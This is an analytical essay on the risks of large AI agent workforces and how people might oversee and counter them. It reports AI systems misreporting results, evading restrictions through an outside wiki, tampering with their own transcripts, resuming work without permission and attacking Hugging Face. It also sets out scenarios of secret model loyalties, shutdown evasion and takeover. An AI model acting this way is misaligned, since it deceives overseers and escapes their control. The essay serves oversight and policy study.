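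The group's operators chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Their software split each attack into small technical tasks and assigned these to copies of Claude. The copies mapped networks, wrote code to exploit weaknesses, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. People approved the main steps, such as the move from scanning a network to breaking into it. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. At those rates, one person could run between 6 and 120 such attacks at once.

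Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in the campaign, and concludes that attackers can now use agents to do the work of "entire teams of experienced hackers". Each operator would have done the work of five to ten people if the estimate measured the hours that people would have needed, but Anthropic based it on the number and speed of requests and on patterns of activity. A thousand automated requests may save a skilled hacker only a few minutes. The campaign also succeeded against only a few of its targets. Claude sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

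Outside experts doubted that the campaign was as autonomous as Anthropic claimed. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen calls it a "hybrid model" and argues that existing scripts could have achieved similar efficiencies. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, thought the attacks were trivial but was worried that AI had largely directed them. The Stack quotes a security consultant complaining that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have reached them. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suggested that Anthropic was exaggerating the danger to win regulation that favoured it. Without the traces or Anthropic's records, outsiders still cannot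 test the 80 to 90 per cent figure.

A recent case gives stronger evidence from outside Anthropic that agents can carry out most of an attack. NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies* carries a Reuters report on a researcher, Snorre Fagerland, who watched a hacker's agents at work in October 2026. Given instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters, the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeeded at over 100, typically after about 23 hours. Fagerland put the cost of the tokens at roughly $5,000. If a person paid $50 an hour had needed an eight-hour day for each site (an invented figure), the same attempts would have cost $480,000. Reuters could not establish how much data the agents took.

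Google reported another case that November. According to Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*, a system called exploit_agent compared software before and after security updates to find the flaw each update had fixed. It then wrote and launched attacks on computers that had not installed the update, without human intervention.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) concludes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individual hackers. In one case, a criminal group's agents did nearly all the work of copying more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. People still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents took.

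These cases show that a shortage of labour had limited how many places one attacker could reach, but they are weaker evidence about how much damage an attacker could do. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) puts the cost of the 2017 WannaCry attack to Britain's National Health Service at £92 million, which is serious but far from a catastrophe. To cause a catastrophe, attackers might have to disable power grids or hospitals in many places and stop people from repairing them. They would need to understand particular machinery and stay hidden while they prepared, and agents may be poorly suited to this. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports Google's view that such tools give up stealth for speed and leave conspicuous traces. In NDTV's *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, Nicholas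 Butts of Microsoft says that AI is still not a better hacker than the best human.

Defenders can run agents too, as Anthropic did when it used Claude to analyse the GTG-1002 data. This could cancel much of the attackers' advantage, although small organisations may be slow to adopt agents.

### Mass-casualty weapons

At most about 2 per cent of the Manhattan Project's workers were at Los Alamos, so agents that replaced every scientist there would have saved little labour. The date of the first bombs depended largely on how quickly the project's plants produced uranium and plutonium.

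Some other weapons, such as biological ones, need far fewer people and much smaller sites. Bales is concerned that a language model could advise a group that could not otherwise develop a biological weapon. The scarce input is expertise, and one copy of a model has as much of it as a million copies. The danger therefore depends mainly on how much expertise the model has and whether it will help.

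More copies of an AI agent could save a group time on reading and planning, but they could not replace controlled materials or physical work. The copies might also all make the same technical mistake and miss it, and finding it may take a physical test. An agent workforce would be more dangerous if used by a government that already had laboratories and materials but few experts.

### Seizing a state

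A coup can succeed with very few soldiers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites the 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967 and the 10 soldiers who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. These groups succeeded because the rest of the army did not stop them. The plotters then needed soldiers, civil servants and other workers to obey them, as every ruler does.

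Davidson and colleagues argue that leaders' dependence on other people spreads power through society, because people can refuse orders they think are wrong. Sufficiently advanced AI would remove this dependence, because software could do the work of officials and robots could do the work of soldiers. Leaders could have these systems trained to obey them personally, perhaps during a war, when few people would have time to object. Strikes would then lose much of their force, and a leader who took power in a coup could replace even the supporters who had helped.

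A government already has millions of employees, so agents would increase its control over its workforce more than the size of that workforce. They would add more labour where a shortage of officials now protects people, because governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. For example, a government with only enough staff to read a few thousand people's messages could use agents to read everyone's. This would not require robots, or AI that is better than the best human experts.

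Davidson and colleagues also describe two ways to seize power without openly replacing the state's employees. The head of an AI company could have its AI researchers build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would pass the loyalty on to later ones, until the army was using models that had it. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, to hack into military robots or to design weapons.

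Most of this depends on AI that surpasses top human experts and on robots that can fully replace soldiers. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that present systems are far from either. They point out that an army would not have to be fully automated, since a few battalions have often been enough for a coup. But those battalions won because other soldiers didn't resist, sometimes because they thought the coup had popular support. Soldiers might be more willing to fight robots that answered to one person.

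### Keeping a plot secret

Plotters also have to worry that one of their accomplices will talk. If each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so in a year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n accomplices talks is

1 − 0.99^n.

The chance that a plot leaks within a year is about 10 per cent with 10 accomplices, 63 per cent with 100 and almost 100 per cent with 1,000. If a plot needs 100 accomplices for three years, the chance is 95 per cent. Only people who know enough to expose the plan count as accomplices. Most of the Manhattan Project's workers did not know what they were helping to build, and people whom an agent hired for separate errands might not know either.

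Davidson and colleagues make the same argument about building a private army, but without the numbers. At present this takes many people a long time, so somebody would notice and stop it. If AI systems designed the weapons and robots made them, a handful of people could keep the project secret. Using agents in place of 90 of 100 accomplices would cut the yearly chance of a leak from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent, but it would not hide the factories, their deliveries or their electricity use.

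The calculation changes if copies can also report a plot. If a million copies each had a one-in-a-million chance of reporting it and decided independently, the chance of a leak would be about 63 per cent, the same as for 100 people with a 1 per cent chance each. Members of a very large AI workforce would therefore have to be far more reliable than human accomplices to keep the risk of a leak the same.

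Copies of one model seldom decide independently, so plotters may be unable to recruit even one copy if training has taught the model to refuse such work, and may recruit nearly all of them if it hasn't. A general who sounds out one colonel may be arrested, but a plotter who runs the model privately can find out in advance how it will respond by making the request thousands of times.

But such a test could miss rare exceptions. None of the 1,200 or so agents on the message board in July told a human what was happening. If they had decided independently, the chance of an agent reporting could still be as high as 1 in 400. At that rate, a million copies would almost certainly include some that reported. Those copies would also need to reach someone who would believe them.

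A copy can refuse a task only if it recognises that the task is wrong. The GTG-1002 operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms, and they divided the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. Davidson and colleagues expect AI systems to have less context than people and to be easier to fool. Anthropic's monitoring detected the GTG-1002 campaign because of its scale and length. Plotters who rent copies from a company therefore risk being detected by that company, a risk they would avoid by running the copies on their own computers.

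Refusal could matter most at the start of a plot. Davidson and colleagues note that other models might detect and oppose the first attempt to create a secret loyalty. If the attempt succeeded and models with that loyalty took over a company's AI research, they would help build it into their successors. People could still discover the loyalty, but only if they kept checking how the company trained its models.

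### An AI takeover

Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay by Holden Karnofsky, argues that AI systems could overpower humanity through numbers alone, without being cleverer than people. Karnofsky assumes that a model can do more or less any job that a person can do remotely. Drawing on earlier research by Cotra, he supposes that training the model takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used to train it could then run copies for

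10³⁰/10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 300 million years, which is enough for several hundred million copies to work for a year each. That is roughly a hundred times the staff of the largest human employer and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on each, so Karnofsky thinks there could soon be billions.

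The result depends heavily on how much computation the model takes to train and to run. If it took a tenth as much to train and ten times as much to run, the calculation would give about three million copies. Karnofsky argues that under more cautious assumptions such a model would arrive later but in more copies, because computers would have improved by then. His original figure is not far above the top of Chan and colleagues' more recent range of 2 to 200 million for one developer.

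Besides his premise about numbers, he asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AI systems that coordinate with one another to overthrow humanity. He argues that the systems could win if this happened, but he does not try to show in the essay that it will.

Karnofsky argues that AI systems could survive attempts to switch off their computers by getting people to rent property and servers for them through persuasion, payment or threats. They could also stay on a company's own machines and fake evidence that they were doing its work. From a safe base, they could develop weapons, recruit more people and take control of robots.

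The copies would struggle to hide on the scale he describes. At $50 a day each, 300 million copies would cost about $5.5 trillion a year, and no customer could spend that much unnoticed. They would have to remain in large data centres whose owners can see how much electricity and computing power is being used, though perhaps not what the work is for. A much smaller group could hide more easily, but it would lose its advantage in numbers.

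The copies would also have to revolt at the same time. Karnofsky compares this to a revolution, in which people keep quiet until they think enough others will join. The evidence so far is mixed. Training in teamwork made Avalon-M1's agents less willing to risk relying on others in the stag hunt game, while most of the agents active on the July message board quickly joined the attack on Hugging Face. But the agents on the board all wanted to pass the same test, so we can't infer from their behaviour whether copies with different jobs would join a revolt.

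Karnofsky thinks the AI systems of other governments and companies would not keep rogue ones in check if AI systems everywhere were willing to work together towards goals that people did not share. This assumes much more than cooperation among copies of one model, because models from competing developers would have to take the same side. Agents in AISI's hacking test both helped and attacked one another. Any models that stayed loyal to people would add to the defenders' numbers.

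A coup by the people who control a data centre would avoid several of these difficulties. They would not have to hide their use of computing power from its owner, and the copies would only need to obey instructions, without forming a common goal of their own. Other countries, companies and armed forces could still oppose the coup and make it fail. Davidson and colleagues warn that even after a successful coup, AI systems that had only pretended to be loyal might seize power for themselves.

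## How people can oversee more agents than they can watch

A developer that reads what its agents write could catch a plot, or an honest mistake, before it does harm. But agents write much faster than people read. Suppose that the 30,000 or so agents on Anthropic's busiest internal platform each wrote 500,000 tokens in eight hours, the figure Chan and colleagues use for a researcher's working day. Together they would write

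30,000 × (5 × 10⁵) = 1.5 × 10¹⁰ tokens.

A person who reads 330 tokens a minute, or about 250 words, can read about 158,000 tokens in the same eight hours. Reading everything would take about 95,000 people, more than three for each agent. If the agents ran day and night, it would take three shifts of readers, or about 284,000 people. Reading a 1 per cent sample would take about 950 people per shift.

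### What a sample misses

Sampling works well when many agents misbehave. If readers pick 1 per cent of the agents at random and read everything they write, the chance of picking at least one of k misbehaving agents is about

1 − 0.99^k.

If 700 agents were misbehaving, the number that attacked Hugging Face in July, the sample would almost certainly include at least one of them. The chance falls to 3 per cent if only three are misbehaving. The formula also assumes that readers will recognise misbehaviour when they see it.

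Readers may not recognise harm that comes from how several steps fit together. Suppose ten agents each carry out one harmless-looking step of a plan, and a reader has to see at least two of the steps to become suspicious. A 1 per cent sample has about a 0.4 per cent chance of including two or more, and even then they might go to different readers. The hackers who used Claude in 2025 divided their attack into harmless-looking steps like these.

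Developers can improve on random sampling by reviewing every action that affects the outside world, such as a payment or an email to a stranger. This helps only if they know in advance which kinds of action could be dangerous.

### When code outgrew its reviewers

Software companies already have more machine-written work than their staff can check. A programmer normally submits a change as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before it is merged into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By the end of the study, each active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as before, and the company labelled about 90 per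 cent of them as written by AI.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from 19 to 84 per cent. The number that no person reviewed therefore grew roughly ninefold. People also reviewed less thoroughly. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half.

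The share of changes that the company had to reverse did not rise afterwards. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that reversals are a poor measure of hidden defects. They would probably not reveal a fault that an agent had planted for later use.

Reviewers of other software have cut back too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People reviewed about 80 per cent of those with no trace of AI. For developers who ran fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30 per cent. In a fixed set of active projects, it fell to about 40 per cent. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36 per cent as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted code as they had on code in early 2024. Comments on other code also fell, to 46 per cent of the early 2024 rate.

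Developers disagree about whether people should review the code at all. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the instructions that the company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." The software researcher Martin Monperrus also thinks people should not review it, because review works only when the reviewer and the producer work at similar speeds. *The Final Bottleneck* (2026) considers slowing the producer down instead, as the software project Pi does by automatically closing pull requests from people it has not chosen to trust. The essay argues that if machines can't be accountable, people need to be able to understand what the machines produce.

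### Whether human effort must grow with the work

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models how much human effort a job takes when agents do most of it. The job consists of E decisions. A share ν of them are novel, meaning that the agent can't predict what the person wants and has to be told. Total human effort is

H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E,

where the three c terms are the effort per decision that people spend on checking the work, correcting it and dividing it up. Better agents make the terms in brackets smaller. But unless all four fall to zero, ten times as much work still takes ten times as much human effort. In an invented example, if 100 hours of agent work need one hour of a person's time, 30,000 agents need 300 people and three million agents need 30,000.

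The more reliable an agent is, the less often a person has to check its work. If an agent gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, a person has to check every four steps to have at least an 80 per cent chance that the work between checks is free of errors. At 99 per cent, the person can check every 22 steps.

Liang acknowledges that proportional growth follows almost directly from the model's assumptions, and lists ways they could fail. A computer may be able to check the result, as Lean did with the Navier–Stokes proof. One high-level decision may settle many smaller ones. Or an agent may learn a person's preferences as a job goes on and ask fewer questions, so the effort of instructing it could grow only with the logarithm of the job's size. Even if none of this happens, the same staff could keep up with ten times as much work if each task needed a tenth of the attention.

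The model treats errors as random, so it is more useful for estimating the cost of good work than for preventing sabotage. Someone who has seen a thousand good results will reasonably check the next one less closely, and could miss one that an agent deliberately falsified.

### Review by other AI models

Software can read everything the agents write. Anthropic's monitors analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026. If such a monitor wrongly flagged one harmless decision in 10,000 (an invented rate), a billion decisions a month would produce 100,000 false alarms, or about 3,200 a day. If each took five minutes to dismiss, about 34 people could handle them, whereas reading a 1 per cent sample of the decisions would take 950 people.

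AI review doesn't always save people work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) studied software projects that adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer. Afterwards, the projects' maintainers reviewed about 10 per cent more pull requests, with about 14 per cent more comments on each.

A more serious problem is correlated failure. Two independent monitors that each miss 10 per cent of violations would together miss only 1 per cent, but two copies of one model might miss the same 10 per cent. A monitor may also come to share the outlook of the agents it watches, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when Wijk and colleagues used it to study the July message board. Will Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Cooperative AI Foundation) that copies may become misaligned together when they are in the same situation. Monitoring with another developer's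 model should reduce this risk, though companies may not want a competitor's model to read their research.

### Separating agents and recording what they share

Keeping agents apart limits how far a bad idea can spread, but it is hard to do. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark of Anthropic, describes a second case in which OpenAI's agents found an unintended way to communicate. They were supposed to read the internet without writing to it, but they managed to post on an obscure German wiki, where they shared answers and techniques for getting round their restrictions.

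Ordinary businesses have the same weakness. HCR Law's *When The AI Ghosts Start Talking To Each Other* (2026) warns that supposedly separate AI systems can exchange information through shared databases and workflows. Agents can potentially communicate through anything that one can change and another can read, and closing every such channel would also prevent useful teamwork. Even completely separated copies of one model could make the same bad decision.

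A developer can instead record what agents write in the places they share, which greatly reduces the amount to read. The agents that worked on Navier–Stokes wrote about 130 billion tokens, which would take one person about 820,000 working days to read. If their 2.7 million messages averaged 100 tokens (an invented figure), reading only the messages would take about 1,700 working days.

In July, agents posted nearly 1,200 messages in the board's first three hours. If each was 100 tokens long, one person could have read them all in less than a working day. But nobody at OpenAI was reading them, because the board was not an official channel. A log therefore has to cover every shared system, not only the ones intended for messages. Chan and colleagues note that the agents in July also tried to tamper with their own transcripts, so the log has to be stored where agents can't change it.

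### Limits on the size of a group

*It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) argues that large groups of agents "should be outlawed". Davenport, who has co-written a book on agents, believes that agents need a human supervisor and that people can keep track of only a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten". This is an estimate of the span of control, the number of workers one supervisor can direct and check. If ten agents each wrote 500,000 tokens, a person could read only about 3 per cent of the total, so supervising them can't mean reading everything.

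Davenport quotes researchers at Google DeepMind who consider ease of monitoring the most important factor in whether shared governance works. They hope that agents will monitor one another, but admit that nobody has worked out how to achieve this. Davenport concludes that people have to do the monitoring, and that they can't if there are too many agents.

One objection to a ban is that it would prevent useful work. CBS News cites hospital administration and biomedical research as examples, and Anthropic's Frontier Red Team says simple groups of agents can already do well on problems that divide naturally into parallel parts. But a ban might prevent less useful work than these examples suggest, since ten teams of ten did better than one team of 100 in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

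Those ten teams also show that a limit on group size would achieve little by itself. A company could comply by dividing 30,000 agents into 3,000 groups of ten, and it would still need 3,000 supervisors if each took one group. The limit might not have applied to the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI had deployed every agent to work alone. A rule to prevent something similar would have to limit how many agents can reach one another, whether or not their owner meant them to cooperate.

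### A person answerable for each group

Companies could also make one named person responsible for each group, with the authority to stop it. This would make it harder for everyone involved to assume that someone else was watching. It would also give the agents somebody to tell, which some of the agents in July thought they lacked.

But naming a person does not give them the time or knowledge to supervise. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers kept up mainly by approving more changes without comment. Someone responsible for 1,000 agents could do the same, and the company's records would show that a person had approved everything. The rule would do more good if the person could refuse more agents than they could follow, which would in practice limit the group's size.

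### Testing groups as well as models

Developers usually test one model's behaviour at a time. Bariach and Law (2026) argue in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that this safety work is essential but not enough. They imagine 100 fishing boat captains who hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, but the ten who carry on return with a catch, so fewer captains may obey the next warning. Similarly, well-behaved agents may lose out to agents with different values. Bariach and Law therefore want as much investment in the rules and incentives that govern how agents interact as in training each model.

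Their argument suggests that developers should test whole groups of agents. Anderson draws a related lesson from recent incidents, that safe behaviour in individual agents often does not carry over to groups. In July, the agent stopped because it lacked permission, then resumed when a peer told it to go ahead. It might have passed a test if it had been tested alone.

Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025) proposes that companies test how different models interact and publish the results, as they already do for single models. Governments might have to require this, because companies may not want to share data with competitors.

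Such tests would be expensive and incomplete. Running an agent for eight hours costs about $420 at OpenAI's list prices, so an eight-hour test with 1,000 agents would cost about $420,000. Rare behaviour might appear only after many tests. A group of 1,000 might also behave differently from one of 10,000, or from one that included other companies' agents. The tests would also need a secure environment, since the attack on Hugging Face began in a test.

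### What developers have agreed to and what the law requires

OpenAI has acknowledged the wiki incident and, according to Import AI, said it is working on a framework for when and how to share such incidents. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, the news agency ANI reported.

Embedded evaluators could see much more than outsiders do now, but the terms of their access would determine how much they could see and publish, as they did for METR at Anthropic and for Wijk and colleagues at OpenAI. War on the Rocks' *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI* criticises AI companies for keeping so much control over how they are scrutinised, and warns that their calls to slow down could become "performative restraint".

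Chan and colleagues propose making some of this scrutiny compulsory. Developers would report to governments and independent auditors on how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving, how they oversee their internal agents and what incidents have occurred. They would also report how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems. The amount spent on running AI systems would give regulators a rough measure of each company's agent workforce, which they could compare with the number of people overseeing it.

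For the most capable developers, governments could go further and require independent evaluation before a company uses a new model internally, or place auditors inside the company. Chan and colleagues compare these auditors to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors. Governments could also make continued development conditional on good monitoring, or limit how much a company's models may improve in a given period. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse these powers by slowing every company except one it favoured.

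Chan and colleagues conclude that current reporting rules either do not adequately cover AI research inside a company or do not specify what the company has to report about it. They cite California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice for general-purpose AI under the EU's AI Act, but do not say which shortcoming applies to which. If they are right, a developer could comply with all three without ever telling a regulator how many agents it uses in its own research.

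Two bills in the US Congress would fill part of the gap. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The trade publication Forkast reports that the Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on 3 September, would have the government's standards institute write rules for inventories of agents and tamper-proof logs. The rules would be mandatory for federal contractors and voluntary for the rest of the private sector.

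## How outsiders can limit and counter a hostile agent workforce

None of these measures would bind agents that had left their developer's computers, or criminals running an open-weight model. Stopping those agents would fall to organisations that don't control them: the companies that rent out chips, move money, check identities, offer workers for hire and host model files, and the agents' targets. In July, for example, Hugging Face locked out OpenAI's agents six days before OpenAI began shutting down the test.

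### Chips and model files

A cloud company can close a customer's account or refuse to open one for someone it can't identify. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), reporting on a workshop of 25 experts held in August 2026, suggest that agents might have to give extra information about themselves before renting AI chips, as they would before opening a bank account.

Such checks would do more to limit the size of a hostile workforce than to prevent one from forming. Milkweed estimated that a day of expert work takes about four hours on an H100 chip. At that rate, three million worker-equivalents would need 500,000 chips running day and night, slightly more than OpenAI used to run its models in 2025. Very few companies could supply that many, and they would notice the customer. A hundred worker-equivalents would need only 17 chips, which a small company might rent out with few questions, perhaps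 in a country that does not cooperate with foreign police. Larger groups could hide this way too as models come to need less computation. If each worker needed a hundredth as much, 5,000 chips would be enough for three million.

The checks would require honest customers to hand over documents and wait for approval, and those with good reason to hide from their own government might lose access. The checks also would not stop agents that take over other people's computers.

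Hosts of model files have less power than cloud companies. A host can remove a dangerous open-weight model from its site, but it can't delete the copies that people have already downloaded, and an agent needs only one of them. Removal also takes the model away from researchers and from small organisations that use it for their own defence. Refusing to host a model is most useful before it spreads. After that, defenders have to rely on better models, and AISI estimates that closed models lead open ones by only four to eight months.

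### Money

Banks already check who opens an account, and they can freeze accounts. Hadfield and colleagues propose limiting the kinds of payment an agent can make and agreeing on procedures for freezing accounts linked to rogue agents. They note that new payment systems for agents mostly standardise how agents pay and do little to stop them from accumulating money.

If these limits were too strict, they could push agents towards cryptocurrencies, which Hadfield and colleagues consider especially dangerous because anyone can start using them, nobody has to prove their identity and payments can't be reversed. Stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a fixed value in ordinary money, are a partial exception because the companies that issue the largest ones can freeze tokens held at a particular address. However, an agent could exchange its tokens for another currency before the company froze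 them.

Hadfield and colleagues think extending identity checks across the whole economy would be onerous. They suggest starting with the models instead, by training agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a person has authorised it. This would restrain ordinary agents, but somebody with an open-weight model could train the refusal out.

Delaying payments can slow the growth of a hostile population without requiring anyone to identify its members. In the earlier example, each copy earned $60 a day, cost $50 a day to run and cost $1,500 to add. If clients' money took 30 days to arrive, each new copy would need another $1,500 to cover its running costs until the first payment. The population would then take about 220 days to double, instead of 104. Honest freelancers would also have to wait 30 days for their money, and many of them have rent to pay.

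The security writer Bruce Schneier published an email that apparently came from an AI agent trying to earn money. According to the email, obstacles including anti-bot puzzles and payment delays had stopped the sender before any identity check did. Schneier accepts in the comments on *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* that a person may have been behind it.

### Tracing an agent to a person

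After an agent does harm, investigators have to work out which agent did it and who is responsible. *How to Count AIs* (2026) calls the link between an AI's actions and a human principal "thin" identity. This link is hard to establish because agents have no bodies and can copy themselves, split and merge. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences*, current systems for logging online activity are designed on the assumption that an identifiable human carries out each action.

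Hadfield and colleagues describe a workshop that designed a system much like car number plates. An agent's owner registers it with an independent registry, which records the person or company legally responsible and issues a pseudonymous identifier. Anyone who deals with the agent can ignore the identifier, confirm that it exists, or ask the registry for details such as what the agent has permission to do. The registry could keep the owner's name private unless the agent caused harm and a legal process required disclosure. Companies could start with existing and proposed technical standards, without waiting for a new law.

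Others have proposed similar registers. Werbach, in *Agents, Inc*, draws on existing registers for companies and securities, and Schneier on Security suggests a universal system of identifiers, like computers' IP addresses. Any of these would have to keep up as agents are copied. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent created by another agent should also be traceable to a verified owner, so that a thousand copies could be traced to one owner.

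A hostile agent could decline to register. The system would then restrain it only if banks, cloud companies and other agents refused to deal with unregistered agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) says that governments might go as far as making such dealings illegal. That would also burden people, who might have to keep proving that they are not agents.

An agent could also pay someone to register it, and some jobs on RentAHuman have already asked people to pose as someone else. The registry would then lead investigators to a person who might know very little, though they could still question that person and cancel the registration. They might be able to do neither if the registry is in an uncooperative country.

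Some governments are considering a different kind of accountability. Hadfield and colleagues report that a bill before Argentina's congress would give legal personhood to companies that people own and agents run, and that Delaware introduced a similar proposal in July 2026. People harmed by such a company could sue it directly. But its owners might use it to avoid liability, and an agent acting outside its instructions might find it easier to open accounts in a company's name than in a borrowed human name.

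### Hiring sites and false workers

A site where agents hire people can refuse a job or withhold payment. Since its workers can't tell who is hiring them, it could also verify the client before riskier jobs, such as opening accounts or entering buildings. This would add cost and delay to a $10 errand, and a client who split a plan into harmless-looking errands could still get them all approved. An agent turned away from one site could pose as a human client on another, or email people directly.

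Employers face the opposite problem, because agents can pose as workers. CyberScoop claims that one operator can field a hundred synthetic employees for the cost of one real salary. *Virtual Agent Economies* describes a possible defence called proof of personhood, a credential showing that an account belongs to a unique human being. Some systems check a person's connections to people already verified, and others scan the iris. An agent fielding a hundred false workers would then need to borrow or buy credentials from a hundred people, any of whom might expose the scheme.

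### Rules for markets of agents

A market in which agents hire one another could make good behaviour a condition of entry. Tomašev and colleagues describe digital certificates that record an agent's past work. For example, a marketplace might sign a certificate after each successful sale, and the next buyer could check the signature before trading. Agents under one owner could try to build false reputations by trading among themselves, so the market's operator would have to look for suspicious patterns, such as circular payments.

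*Distributional AGI Safety* adds a bond, which an agent would deposit before a high-stakes task and lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. To deter a purely profit-seeking agent, the bond has to exceed

gain from cheating ÷ chance of detection.

If an agent could gain $1,000 by cheating and had a 10 per cent chance of being caught (both figures are invented), a bond that it forfeits if caught would have to be more than $10,000 to make cheating unprofitable on average. Honest agents would have to tie up the same sum, which would favour large companies. A bond might not deter an agent whose goal is something other than money.

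The paper also proposes automatic halts, like those that stop trading on a stock exchange. A sudden rise in transactions, or one group gaining an unusual share of resources, would trigger them. The market could first charge more for each transaction or limit how often particular agents can act, then pause all non-essential activity if that failed. The July message board might have triggered a halt, because it drew in 53 agents within three hours. A population that doubled every 104 days probably would not, because it would grow by less than 1 per cent a day.

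Automatic defences can also do damage. *Schneier on Security* describes a hypothetical cloud failure in 2028 after which agents automatically rent servers elsewhere. The other cloud companies' agents mistake the rush for an attack and lock out new customers, and the disruption spreads to electricity and traffic. A hostile group might try to trigger a halt, so a market would need a way to restart safely as well as a way to stop.

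Competition may weaken all these rules, because checks make an agent slower and more expensive. Tomašev and colleagues hope that customers will pay more for agents with safety certificates, but warn that risks are hard to estimate in advance. They also expect safety to conflict with usefulness, because a market sealed off from the outside would contain accidents but produce little of value, and each connection to the outside gives agents a way to cause harm. People could approve the important actions, but a capable group of agents might overwhelm them with requests or manipulate them. No single company can keep a market closed, since its rivals may connect their agents to the wider economy.

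### When attackers and defenders both add workers

Where refusal fails, the targets have to defend themselves, and they can use agents too. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when both sides of a conflict invest more. One of its models concerns zero-days, which are software flaws known to an attacker but not to the defenders.

Suppose that a system has N flaws, and that attackers and defenders search for them independently. Attackers find A and defenders find and repair D, where neither number exceeds N. The expected number of flaws that only the attackers know about is

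A × (N − D)/N.

Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find 10. On average, attackers will have nine that the defenders missed. If both sides work five times as hard and find 50 each, attackers will have 25. If both find 90, the number falls back to nine, and if both find all 100, it falls to zero. More labour on both sides therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later.

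Defenders have an advantage because the number of flaws is limited. Attackers can use only the flaws that defenders have missed, so a thorough search leaves them few. But the search has to be very thorough. If defenders found 90 of 100 flaws and attackers found 10 at random, attackers would still have, on average, one that defenders had missed, and one may be enough to break in.

Nobody knows how many flaws most software contains, so it is hard to tell whether attackers or defenders would gain from the next doubling of labour. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous, but point out that automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would favour defenders. If both sides used copies of one model that found flaws in the same order, defenders who searched at least as hard as the attackers would leave them no flaws to exploit. Correlated failure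 would then help the defence, at least until attackers switched to a different model.

The model also assumes that no new flaws appear during the search. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites Andrew Lohn's prediction that AI will increase the number and complexity of products to defend. Human reviewers are also falling behind the code that agents write, so more new flaws can get through. Defenders gain in the long run only if they find flaws faster than programmers and their agents add them.

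Murphy and Stone describe a small success for defenders in 2024, when Google used AI to find a flaw that human reviewers had missed in SQLite, a widely used database program. The flaw was repaired before that version reached the public. Murphy and Stone think Google and similar companies may soon have teams of agents checking all the software they rely on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that tools for finding flaws can also help attackers, so it matters whether attackers or defenders get them first.

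### Organisations that install repairs late

Security updates protect an organisation only after it installs them, and many organisations are slow to do so. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. They call organisations that neglect security "trailing-edge".

For these organisations, finding more flaws can make things worse for a time. Attackers can learn from an update which flaw it fixed, as the exploit_agent system did. If they can turn every published fix into an attack, an organisation that has installed none of the updates is exposed to all the flaws that either side has found.

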